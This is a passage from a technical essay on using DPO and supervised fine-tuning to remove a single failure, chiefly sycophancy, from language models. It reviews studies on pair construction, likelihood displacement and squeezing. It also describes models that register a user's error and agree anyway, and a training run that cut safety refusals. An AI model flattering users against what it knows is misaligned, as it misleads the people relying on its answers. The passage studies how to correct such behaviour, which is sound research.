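**Sampling.** Here the rejected answer is a failure that the model really produces. If the chosen answer is also one of the model's samples, and the developers sort the samples only by whether they fail, the first training step has a simple form. Let $P$ be the model's probability of failing on a prompt. Averaged over the model's failing answers, the gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla_\theta \log P$. Averaged over its other answers, it is $\nabla_\theta \log (1-P)$. Every pair starts with the same weight, so the average DPO update points along

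$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{1-P}{P}$$

This direction raises the odds of not failing, which is what the developers want. Training may still change other behavior, because the weights are shared. If the model's failures usually open with "Yes", that opening will become less likely too. But no outside writer's habits get into the data.

The sorting is essential because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all of the model's answers, good and bad. Pan and colleagues use this to analyse a setting in which the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples that nobody has checked for failures. For small $\beta$, the update is approximately SFT on the chosen answers, plus a penalty on distance from the reference model. Their experimental results are consistent with this. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT on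 the same chosen answers scored 35.8, both up from 12.7. A developer who rejects random outputs of a model that fails once in a thousand answers is therefore mostly doing SFT. At that rate, finding each real failure takes about a thousand samples.

One way to build a pair is to plant the failure in a good answer, for example by swapping "Canberra" for "Sydney". This keeps the length, tone and author the same, so the two answers differ in little besides the failure. But the planted failure may not resemble the real one. A model that caves in to users may write "Yes, you're right!" and never "The capital is Sydney." In the idealized analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), an answer that never appears in the pairs gets no update. However, when Kim and colleagues trained a real network for one step on a single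 pair, an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. So a planted failure probably helps to the extent that the network represents it like the real one. Training on pairs of such similar answers can also make the chosen answer less likely, which the next section covers.

**Editing.** The developers keep the model's real failure as the rejected answer, and an editor repairs it with as few changes as possible. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, did this for general quality. They asked GPT-4-turbo to revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct for clarity, correctness and engagement, and compared the resulting pairs with three other kinds built from the same 32,000 prompts. The overlap in the table is the share of distinct tokens that appear in both answers. The last two columns give the change in percentage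 points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a general benchmark, at the best point of DPO training:

| Pairs | Overlap | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision preferred to the model's own answer | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked by a judge | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| Answers from two other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 |
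| GPT-4-turbo's own answer preferred to the model's | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare, because in both, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. Under DPO, the model improved when GPT-4-turbo revised its answers and got worse when GPT-4-turbo wrote new ones. SFT on those new answers improved the model on both versions, so the answers weren't bad. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the model learns from any difference between the two answers, and that many of the differences in the last row had little to do with quality.

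However, the revisions were less minimal than the name suggests. They overlapped with the original answers only four points more than two separate answers from the same model overlapped with each other. In the paper's example, the revision corrects a miscount of Parisian restaurants in a table but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. DPO on the revised pairs made answers 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 for DPO on judged pairs of the model's own answers. The best result for revised pairs, a gain of 7.65 points, came from a different loss that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

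For a narrow repair, the editor would need stricter instructions than "improve this answer". The editor should remove the false agreement and leave everything else unchanged, including any clumsiness.

The easiest way to label pairs is to take answers from two models and count the better model's answer as chosen. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*. They acknowledge that people could prefer the stronger model's answer for many reasons. That is tolerable when the aim is a better model in general, but it makes such pairs poorly suited to removing one fault.

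Studies disagree on how well these pairs work, even for improving general quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, as good as the 63.0 from a standard dataset that relied on much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge. Curci and colleagues tried the approach with several other pairs of models and got worse results. In one comparison, a standard dataset of answers from many models raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score by 4.8 points, while datasets from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They attribute this to the trained model learning the habits of the two models that wrote the answers. Using answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models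 they trained.

Geng and colleagues' success is not a reason to use such pairs for a narrow repair, though, because training on them changes much more than one behaviour. Their model's score on a mathematics test improved from 31.2 to 42.6, and its score for following formatting instructions improved from 71.3 to 78.6.

### How far apart the answers should be

Advice on preference data conflicts here. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one camp that wants the largest possible gap in quality between the two answers and another that wants minimal differences. It then derives an ideal distribution for the rejected answers, on the assumption that the chosen ones are ordinary samples from the reference model. With $\pi^*$ for the model the developers want, it can be written as

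$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta}$$

For a narrow repair, $\pi^*$ is the reference model with failures made rarer and all other answers kept in the same proportions to one another. If the developers want to cut the odds of failure by a factor of a thousand and $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answers should be ordinary samples like the chosen ones, but with about twice the odds of failure.

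Most of the rejected answers would then be good, but those pairs are useful. When a pair contains two good answers and each is equally likely to be the chosen one, the loss is lowest if training leaves their relative probability unchanged. If every chosen answer succeeds and every rejected answer fails, the dataset never compares two good answers, so it doesn't restrain changes in their relative probability. Real training won't reach the exact optimum that the formula describes, but the formula suggests that developers could limit accidental changes by mixing in some pairs of good answers, with the chosen one picked at random. In Geng and colleagues' section-heading experiment, pairs with equal numbers of headings left the number of headings almost unchanged.

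### Adding users who are right

A pair can meet every condition above and still teach the wrong rule. If every user in the data is wrong, the chosen answer always disagrees and the rejected one always agrees. The rule "always disagree" then fits the data as well as "disagree when the user is wrong", and is simpler.

A two-sided set removes that option by including prompts on which the user is right:

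| User's claim | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Sydney. | No, the capital is Canberra. | Yes, the capital is Sydney. |
| The capital is Canberra. | Yes, the capital is Canberra. | No, the capital is Sydney. |

Suppose training makes disagreement more likely everywhere, so that $\beta m$ is 2 on the Sydney prompt and $-2$ on the Canberra prompt. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 on the Sydney pair but rises to 2.13 on the Canberra pair. The average loss rises from 0.69 to 1.13, so the optimizer moves away from blanket disagreement.

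The second row also cancels many accidental differences. If answers that disagree tend to be longer, or to open with "No", that feature now appears in the chosen answer in one half of the data and in the rejected answer in the other. The second row doesn't cancel a difference that follows the label in both halves. For example, if a stronger model writes all of the chosen answers, its style still predicts the label.

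A model could satisfy both rows by memorizing that "Canberra" is preferred to "Sydney", so developers need to test it on questions that were not in the training data. The set also protects only the good behaviour it contains. The weight-deletion experiment of Shapira and colleagues made models less willing to accept valid corrections, and neither row above covers a user who corrects the model's own mistake. Covering that case would take more pairs, in which the model has answered wrongly and the chosen answer accepts the correction. Developers can also balance SFT data this way, by building matched prompts.

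### A two-sided set against shuffled preferences

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained two small models on a set of this kind. Pandey examined whether a model that gives in to a false claim fails to register the error or registers it and agrees anyway, and whether training changes that.

The prompts came from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions. In each prompt, the user states a belief about the answer and asks, "Am I correct?" The chosen answer agreed if the belief was right, and disagreed and gave the correction if it was wrong. Pandey trained on 1,000 pairs and held out another 100. The training used DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and updated only small matrices added to the attention layers.

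The control was a sham run that used the same prompts and pool of answers, but with the chosen and rejected answers swapped at random. The sham model therefore received the same number of updates on similar text, but had no consistent preference to learn.

Pandey used probes, which are simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pandey trained each probe to separate prompts with a wrong belief from prompts with a right one, then tested it on true and false statements with no user opinion. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

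| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy before training | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophancy after training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe score before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score after training | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy nearly disappeared in Mistral and fell by almost half in Gemma. The probe scores stayed within 0.05 of their starting values, the margin Pandey had set in advance for treating them as equivalent. So the training changed the models' answers but left the signal that a statement is false largely unchanged.

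In Pandey's interpretation, the training masks the mechanism behind sycophancy without removing it, so other prompts might bring the agreement back. That worry is reasonable, but for a narrow repair the surviving signal is also useful, because a model that should disagree only with wrong users has to detect which users are wrong. If the signal had vanished, the model would more likely have learned to disagree with users whether or not they were wrong.

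Training also linked sycophancy more closely to the distinction between true and false statements inside Mistral. Before training, removing the direction associated with sycophancy from the model's activations slightly widened the measured gap between true and false statements. After training, the same removal narrowed the gap by 18%.

The experiment is incomplete evidence of isolation. The held-out pairs had new questions but reused the training wording, and all conversations had a single turn. With 100 held-out pairs, Mistral's 2% represents one or two answers. More importantly, Pandey does not report, in the section on this training or its two appendices, how often the trained models contradict users who are right. The two-sided set was meant to keep that rate low, so we don't know whether it worked. The sycophancy rate after sham training is also missing. It would show how much of the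 fall came from the preferences, since a rise in random contradiction could also lower sycophancy.

### Whether better chosen answers matter most

All of this puts much of the effort into the rejected answer and how well it matches the chosen one. Pan and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answers is the main factor and the quality of the rejected ones matters less.

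They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and used a reward model to sort several answers per prompt into five quality levels. Then they held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. These are their results on the larger of two prompt sets:

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
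| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Raising the quality of the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while varying the rejected answer across its whole quality range moved the score by only 2.9 points. In another comparison, Pan and colleagues widened the quality gap by changing only the rejected answers, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

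Geng and colleagues trained from the same starting model and found that improving the chosen answers stopped helping much once they reached the level of the model being trained. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmark. In Pan and colleagues' data, improving the chosen answers helps most on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the conversation. On grade-school mathematics, going from low-quality chosen answers to the best ones added only 1.1 points.

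Neither result transfers directly to removing one failure. The reward model gave each answer an overall score, so a "worst" rejected answer is bad in general and needn't contain any particular fault. The experiments therefore varied how bad the rejected answers were overall, whereas a narrow repair depends on which faults they contain. Pan and colleagues' theory also makes this distinction, predicting that DPO does not directly change the probability of an answer that never appears in the pairs. If no rejected answer agrees with a false claim, improving the chosen answers can reduce sycophancy only indirectly, much as SFT would. Once the rejected answer contains the failure, their theory and experiments both indicate that making it worse in other ways adds little. Doing so would also make the failure harder to isolate, because the model would have more differences to learn.

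TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is the benchmark closest to testing for a single fault. Rejected answers mattered more there than on the other benchmarks. Changing them moved the score by up to 3.6 points, compared with 6.1 for the chosen answers. This is suggestive at best, because the scores don't rise or fall steadily with the quality of the rejected answers, and on the smaller prompt set neither the chosen nor the rejected answers had much effect.

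The advice to use the best available chosen answers also assumes that the developers want the model to write better, but for the Sydney failure they only want to correct the error. The model can already produce "Canberra", and a chosen answer that is more eloquent or better informed than its usual writing would teach those qualities along with the correction. For a narrow repair, the safest chosen answer is probably one that is correct and otherwise matches what the model would have written.

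## How preference training can damage other behaviour

Training on even a well-matched pair can make good answers less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

In the first section's example, the log-probability of the Canberra answer rose by 4 and that of the Sydney answer fell by 6, for a margin of 10. If both log-probabilities fall instead, by 4 and 14, the margin and the loss are the same, but the Canberra answer is about 55 times less likely than before training, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. The three-answer example of Yin and colleagues is the extreme case, where the loss is zero and an answer that nobody rated has 80% of the probability.

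Yin and colleagues see some benefit in DPO moving probability to answers outside the training pair. If developers want faster programs, the chosen program may not be the fastest possible, and DPO can make a better one that isn't in the data more likely. A narrow repair rarely benefits from this, because the answers outside the pair are mostly behaviour that should stay the same.

### Likelihood displacement

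During preference training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their smallest experiment uses one prompt and two one-token answers. The prompt contains a statement, and the model says whether it agrees. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. On average, the probability of the preferred token fell as follows:

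| Model | Preference | Before DPO | Lowest point | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

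The top two rows are harmless, though they look alarming, because the model still answers yes. In the other rows, the paired tokens mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The worked example two sections ago can't produce this result, because it treats every logit as independent. In a real model, the last layer stores a vector $w_i$ for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product of $w_i$ with the model's internal vector for the text so far. A pair moves that internal vector towards $w_c - w_r$, which changes every token's logit by

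$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, w_i \cdot (w_c - w_r)$$

Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), because the part they share, which might encode disagreement, cancels. A unit step in this direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, four such steps widen the logit gap between "No" and "Never" by 4, as the loss requires, but they also lower the probability of "No" to 0.13 and raise that of "Yes" to 0.87.

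Real runs are less extreme than this because training also changes the token vectors, which raises the chosen token's logit. But something similar could happen to the Sydney pair. The vectors for "Canberra" and "Sydney" presumably both encode an Australian city. If that shared part cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, the remaining difference may favour "Wellington" as much as "Canberra".

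Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model being trained, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. On the training requests, DPO instead lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out requests.

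Pairs in which both answers were refusals caused the drop on their own, and so did pairs in which neither was. A separate set of human-labelled answers from many models did not.

This complicates the previous section's suggestion to mix in pairs of good answers and pick the chosen one at random. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. A pair that appears only once in the data has a fixed label, so training can still lower the loss by widening the margin between the two answers. Including each pair in both orders would be safer, because the two gradients cancel at the start of training and later push the margin back towards zero.

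The size of the damage also varies a lot. When Luo and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, training for one epoch, the refusal rate on the training requests fell only from 80.5% to 77.0%. Razin and colleagues think displacement may usually be benign for general instruction-following, where DPO has often worked well.

### The conflict with closely matched pairs

Making the two answers as similar as possible, as recommended in the previous section, leaves the model little to learn except how to avoid the failure. But it can also increase the risk of likelihood displacement, because training is most likely to lower the probability of both answers when the model represents them in similar ways.

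For whole answers, Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $S_c$ for the sum of the model's internal vectors at all positions of the chosen answer and $S_r$ for the same sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = S_c \cdot S_r - S_c \cdot S_c$$

Pairs of nearly identical answers score close to zero, and pairs of unrelated answers of similar length usually score well below zero. Scores far above zero tend to come from pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer, since its sum has more terms.

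To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. In every model, the chosen answers lost more probability when the group had a higher score. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. The chosen answers gained probability at almost every edit distance.

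So similar wording is not the problem in itself, and the conflict is less severe than it first seems. A repair pair also contains one failure and one success, and in the refusal data such mixed pairs tended to score lower than pairs of the same kind of answer. The uncertain case is a planted failure that changes only one city name in a sentence. People see opposite answers, but most of the model's internal vectors are the same for both. It would be worth computing the score for pairs like these before training, which takes one pass of the model over the data.

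### The squeezing effect

It helps to distinguish likelihood displacement from the squeezing effect, though Luo and colleagues treat them as the same phenomenon. Displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Squeezing is one mechanism behind that fall, and it depends on how unlikely the rejected answer already is.

For a single choice of token, Ren and Sutherland prove that a training step that penalises the rejected token lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other token. They don't prove how the remaining tokens change, but those that were already unlikely tend to lose probability. They lose more when the rejected token is also unlikely or when one token has most of the probability.

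This table applies one unit step against the failure, with no chosen token to offset it:

| | Rare failure: before | After | Common failure: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest good token | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.350 | 0.516 |
| Another good token | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| A third good token | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Failure | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.505 | 0.320 |

When the failure is common, the training step raises the probability of every good token. When it is rare, the step lowers the failure's probability by only 0.008 but raises that of the most likely good token by 0.103. Almost all of that increase comes from the other good tokens, so the step mostly reduces the variety of the model's good answers.

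The pair's strong push on rare failures, described two sections ago as an advantage over SFT, can also damage other behaviour. The chosen token's push cancels the side effects only at the decisive word, so they remain at the unlikely tokens after it, and a rejected answer that the model would hardly ever write can contain many of these. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, which studies models that take images and text, reports that the shrinking weight in DPO is often too weak to stop this, even when the model already separates the pair easily.

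Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in small language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text, and found that almost all of it became less likely under DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they also tracked the model's most likely token at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than SFT raised that of its own targets. DPO had concentrated probability on the tokens that were already most likely. They think this may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability in reinforcement learning.

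Ren and Sutherland argue that self-generated answers reduce squeezing because the model gives its own text a reasonable probability. This supports sampling real failures from the model instead of inventing them. Sampling isn't sufficient protection, though, since the pairs in the refusal experiment were also self-generated.

The proof covers a single training step that lowers the probability of one token, while real training combines many updates that raise some probabilities and lower others. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against extending the result to a whole training run, because training on good answers at the same time may change which tokens gain probability.

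### A margin with no upper limit

Both effects would matter less if training stopped at a moderate margin. With real disagreement about which answer is better, DPO has such a stopping point. Suppose many people compare the same two answers and a share $q$ of them prefers the chosen one. The average loss is lowest where

$$\beta m = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

For $q = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best margin is about 22, and a larger $\beta$ makes it smaller.

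For a known failure, however, the labels all favour the same answer. Nobody who knows the capital prefers the Sydney answer, so $q = 1$ and the right-hand side is infinite. Every increase in the margin lowers the loss, so $\beta$ affects how quickly the gradient shrinks but no longer sets a final margin. Yin and colleagues show that as the loss approaches zero, the rejected answer's probability does too. The reference model therefore restrains training less than the original RLHF formula suggests, and in practice the step size and the number of steps determine how far the model moves.

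Adding examples in which the user is right doesn't change this, because each pair still has a fixed winner. Developers could restore a finite optimum by treating 1% of the labels as reversed, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum would be at a margin of 46, which is too large to restrain training much. IPO, a variant of DPO, minimizes its loss at a chosen finite margin. But the probabilities of both answers can still fall together, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

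### A sycophancy repair that caused loops

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, used DPO against a single failure, sycophancy, in a Chinese-language model for therapy dialogues with autistic children. The resulting model often didn't end its replies. Sycophancy here meant agreeing with a child's mistake or following the child to another subject. If a child says that excavators have wings, for example, a therapist should repeat the question or give a hint rather than agree or offer praise.

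They first trained three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on therapy dialogues with SFT. For the repair, they built 912 preference pairs from the replies of one such model. When a reply was sycophantic, they used it as the rejected answer, and GPT-4.1 produced the chosen answer by correcting it with as few changes as possible. When a reply was good, they used it as the chosen answer, and GPT-4.1 produced the rejected answer by adding a failure to it. An expert removed the pairs that did not follow the therapy method.

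GPT-4.1 judged 58.2% of the Qwen2.5-7B model's replies to the 182 test prompts to be free of sycophancy after the initial SFT. More SFT on the chosen answers raised this to 68.1%, and DPO raised it to 86.8%. But DPO also made the replies nearly twice as long and much more repetitive. In one example, the model corrected the child about the excavator and then repeatedly asked what type of machine it was. Ordinary therapy dialogues deteriorated in the same way, so DPO failed the fourth test of isolation.

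Lai and colleagues traced the loops to the end-of-answer token. They gave each model a complete reference reply and measured the probability that it would stop there. DPO had lowered this probability substantially, and it stayed below the SFT model's over the next 16 tokens. A model that doesn't stop after a finished reply has to keep writing, and repeating its last sentence is an easy way to continue.

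Both answers in a pair end with that token, but the upward and downward pushes on its probability only partly cancel, as with the full stop in the Canberra example. The chosen replies in the training data were about 27% longer on average than the rejected ones. This may have taught the model to continue past the point where a rejected reply stopped, but Lai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

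Their own method, token-level difference DPO (TD-DPO), marks which stretches of the rejected answer also occur in the chosen one. It then replaces the rejected answer's log-probability in the loss with a weighted sum:

$$\log \pi^{w}_\theta(y_r \mid x) = \sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})$$

The weight $w_t$ is 2 for tokens that differ and 0.5 for shared ones. The chosen answer keeps a weight of 1 everywhere. Lai and colleagues also tried the weights on the chosen answer only and on both answers, as well as a masked version that gives shared tokens no weight on either side. Repetition here is the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one:

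| Training | Shared-token weight, chosen / rejected | Free of sycophancy | Tokens per reply | Repetition | Repetition, ordinary dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT only | – | 58.2% | 9.5 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| DPO | 1 / 1 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Weights on chosen only | 0.5 / 1 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Weights on both | 0.5 / 0.5 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Shared tokens masked | 0 / 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
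| TD-DPO (rejected only) | 1 / 0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The masked version reduced sycophancy about as much as plain DPO, with a difference of only two replies, but most of the looping disappeared. This is good evidence that DPO's pushes on shared wording caused the loops and that reducing sycophancy didn't require those pushes.

Lai and colleagues attribute the advantage of the rejected-only version to its smaller drift on shared tokens. The weights may explain this smaller drift. In plain DPO, a shared opening gets a push of +1 from the chosen answer and −1 from the rejected one, which cancel. In TD-DPO the pushes are +1 and −0.5, so the model still gets a net push towards the shared wording, much as in SFT. When only the chosen answer is weighted, the net push is −0.5, which steers the model away from good wording, and that version repeated itself the most on the sycophancy test.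 TD-DPO thus seems to work partly by adding back a mild form of SFT.

TD-DPO still changes behaviour other than the targeted failure. On the sycophancy test, its replies were about a fifth shorter than those of the initial SFT model. On ordinary dialogues, the average negative log-likelihood of the real therapist's reply, where lower is better, rose from 2.25 after SFT to 2.71 with DPO and 2.51 with TD-DPO, so TD-DPO avoided less than half of the increase. The main test also contains only children who are wrong or evasive, so a model that never agreed with anyone could score well on it. Lai and colleagues also trained and tested models on a separate multiple-choice dataset that includes correct suggestions from users. TD-DPO chose the right option 73.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for DPO, but these overall figures don't show how often either model wrongly rejected a correct suggestion.

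Closer pairs did no visible extra harm in the experiment by Lai and colleagues. When they dropped the instruction to make minimal edits, DPO's success rate fell from 86.8% to 84.1% and its repetition rose slightly, from 4.1% to 4.6%. This is weak evidence, because even the minimally edited answers were only 37% similar on average, compared with 22% without the instruction. The published results also list identical length and repetition figures for the comparison model on two different test sets, which looks like a copying error.

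### Repairs and what they cost

The most common repair adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

This raises the probability of the chosen answer when it starts to fall. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals. But the model again learns the length, phrasing and mistakes of the chosen answers, as in ordinary SFT. This effect should be smallest when the chosen answer is close to what the model would have written itself.

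Lai and colleagues tested CPO, a loss that contains such a term but has no reference model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it kept repetition at 0.3%, but only 80.8% of replies were free of sycophancy, compared with 86.8% for DPO. CPO did better than DPO on the other two models, so its failure rate was not consistently higher.

Yin and colleagues adjust the balance automatically. They weight the DPO loss by $\alpha$ and the SFT loss by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the chosen answer's token probabilities. SFT gets a tenth of the weight when this mean is 0.9, and half if displacement lowers it to 0.5. In their code experiments, this loss made the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

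A narrower option is a penalty that acts only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the margin:

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)$$

In the example at the start of this section, the penalty is 0 if the Canberra answer rises by 4, and 4 if it falls by 4. This seems better for isolation than a constant SFT term, because it has no effect unless the chosen answer becomes less likely. But it protects only the chosen answer, so other good answers can still lose probability to the most likely one.

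Filtering removes the dangerous pairs before training. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and this raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rates dropped again. Luo and colleagues removed only half of the pairs, and the refusal rate on held-out requests still rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. Filtering can leave too little data, since 5% of a thousand pairs is fifty. In a narrow repair, it may also remove the closely matched pairs that best isolate the failure. Much of the benefit in the refusal experiment probably came from removing pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Developers can get that benefit more easily by checking that every pair has one answer that fails and one that doesn't.

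Luo and colleagues change the optimizer instead of the loss or the data. Before each update, their method shifts the last layer slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This adds 2–3% to training time. In the refusal experiment, the method raised the refusal rate on held-out requests to 75.4% without filtering and to 87.7% with it. In two other models, it raised the probability of the chosen answers and kept the probability of the most likely answer from growing. But it also made the probability of the rejected answers fall more slowly, so fixing a failure might take longer.

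Ren and Sutherland's remedy is less suitable for teaching a model to avoid a specific failure. They run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, which weakens squeezing because the rejected answers are no longer unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of the usual recipe in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. The rejected answers in general preference data are often decent, but here they are examples of the failure, so the SFT step would teach the model the behaviour that DPO is meant to remove.

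Developers can take smaller training steps and stop early without changing the loss function. Smaller steps alone don't prevent displacement, which the analysis by Razin and colleagues predicts even when steps are infinitely small. They do make it easier to stop in time, but with one-sided labels the developers have to choose the stopping point themselves. If they stop too early, some of the failure remains. The loss is a poor guide to when to stop, and so is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, a figure that Together AI reports to its customers. Both can improve while the probability of the chosen answers collapses. Developers should instead track the log-probability of the chosen answers separately from that of the rejected ones, track the probability that the model ends an answer once it is finished, and regularly read what the model writes on prompts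 unrelated to the failure.

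## Supervised data built to isolate one failure

Plain SFT avoids the damage that comes from lowering the probability of a rejected answer, but the model also learns other patterns in the target responses. Developers can avoid much of this without changing the loss by choosing prompts and targets so that training changes little besides the failure.

### Training on the model's own good answers

The simplest approach is to sample answers from the model, discard those that show the failure, and run SFT on the rest. Suppose the model fails on prompt $x$ with probability $P$. The answers that survive the filter follow the distribution

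$$q(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1-P} & \text{if } y \text{ is free of the failure} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ shows it} \end{cases}$$

With unlimited samples, the average SFT loss on this prompt is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, which training can't change. The KL divergence is zero only when the trained model's distribution equals $q$. The optimum is therefore the model's original distribution with the failures removed and all other answers scaled up by the same factor. If the failure has a probability of 0.1 and two acceptable answers have 0.3 and 0.6, the optimum is 0, 1/3 and 2/3. One acceptable answer is still twice as likely as the other, whereas SFT on a single fixed target would push that target's probability towards 1.

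No other failure-free distribution is closer to the original model. For any distribution $\pi'$ that never fails,

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi' \,\|\, q\right) - \log(1-P)$$

because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $(1-P)\,q$ on every answer that $\pi'$ can give. The last term is fixed, so the distance is smallest when $\pi' = q$. For a failure probability of 0.1 it is about 0.105. The RLHF objective from the first section has the same solution if the reward is zero for good answers and extremely negative for failures. In principle, then, filtered SFT aims at exactly what a narrow repair needs.

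The drawback is that learning slows as the failure becomes rarer. The average step on the logits is now $\eta\,(q - p)$, which lowers a failing token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability and raises the others by amounts proportional to $P$. Pairs sampled from the model don't have this problem, because their first step raises the odds of not failing regardless of how low $P$ is.

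To see how much this matters, suppose that training changes only the log-odds of failing. Filtered SFT lowers them at a rate of $P$, and sampled pairs with a constant weight lower them at a rate of 1. The time needed, in arbitrary units, is then:

| Failure rate | Filtered SFT | Sampled pairs, constant weight |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% | 10 | 2.2 |
| From 10% to 1% | 92 | 2.4 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 902 | 2.3 |

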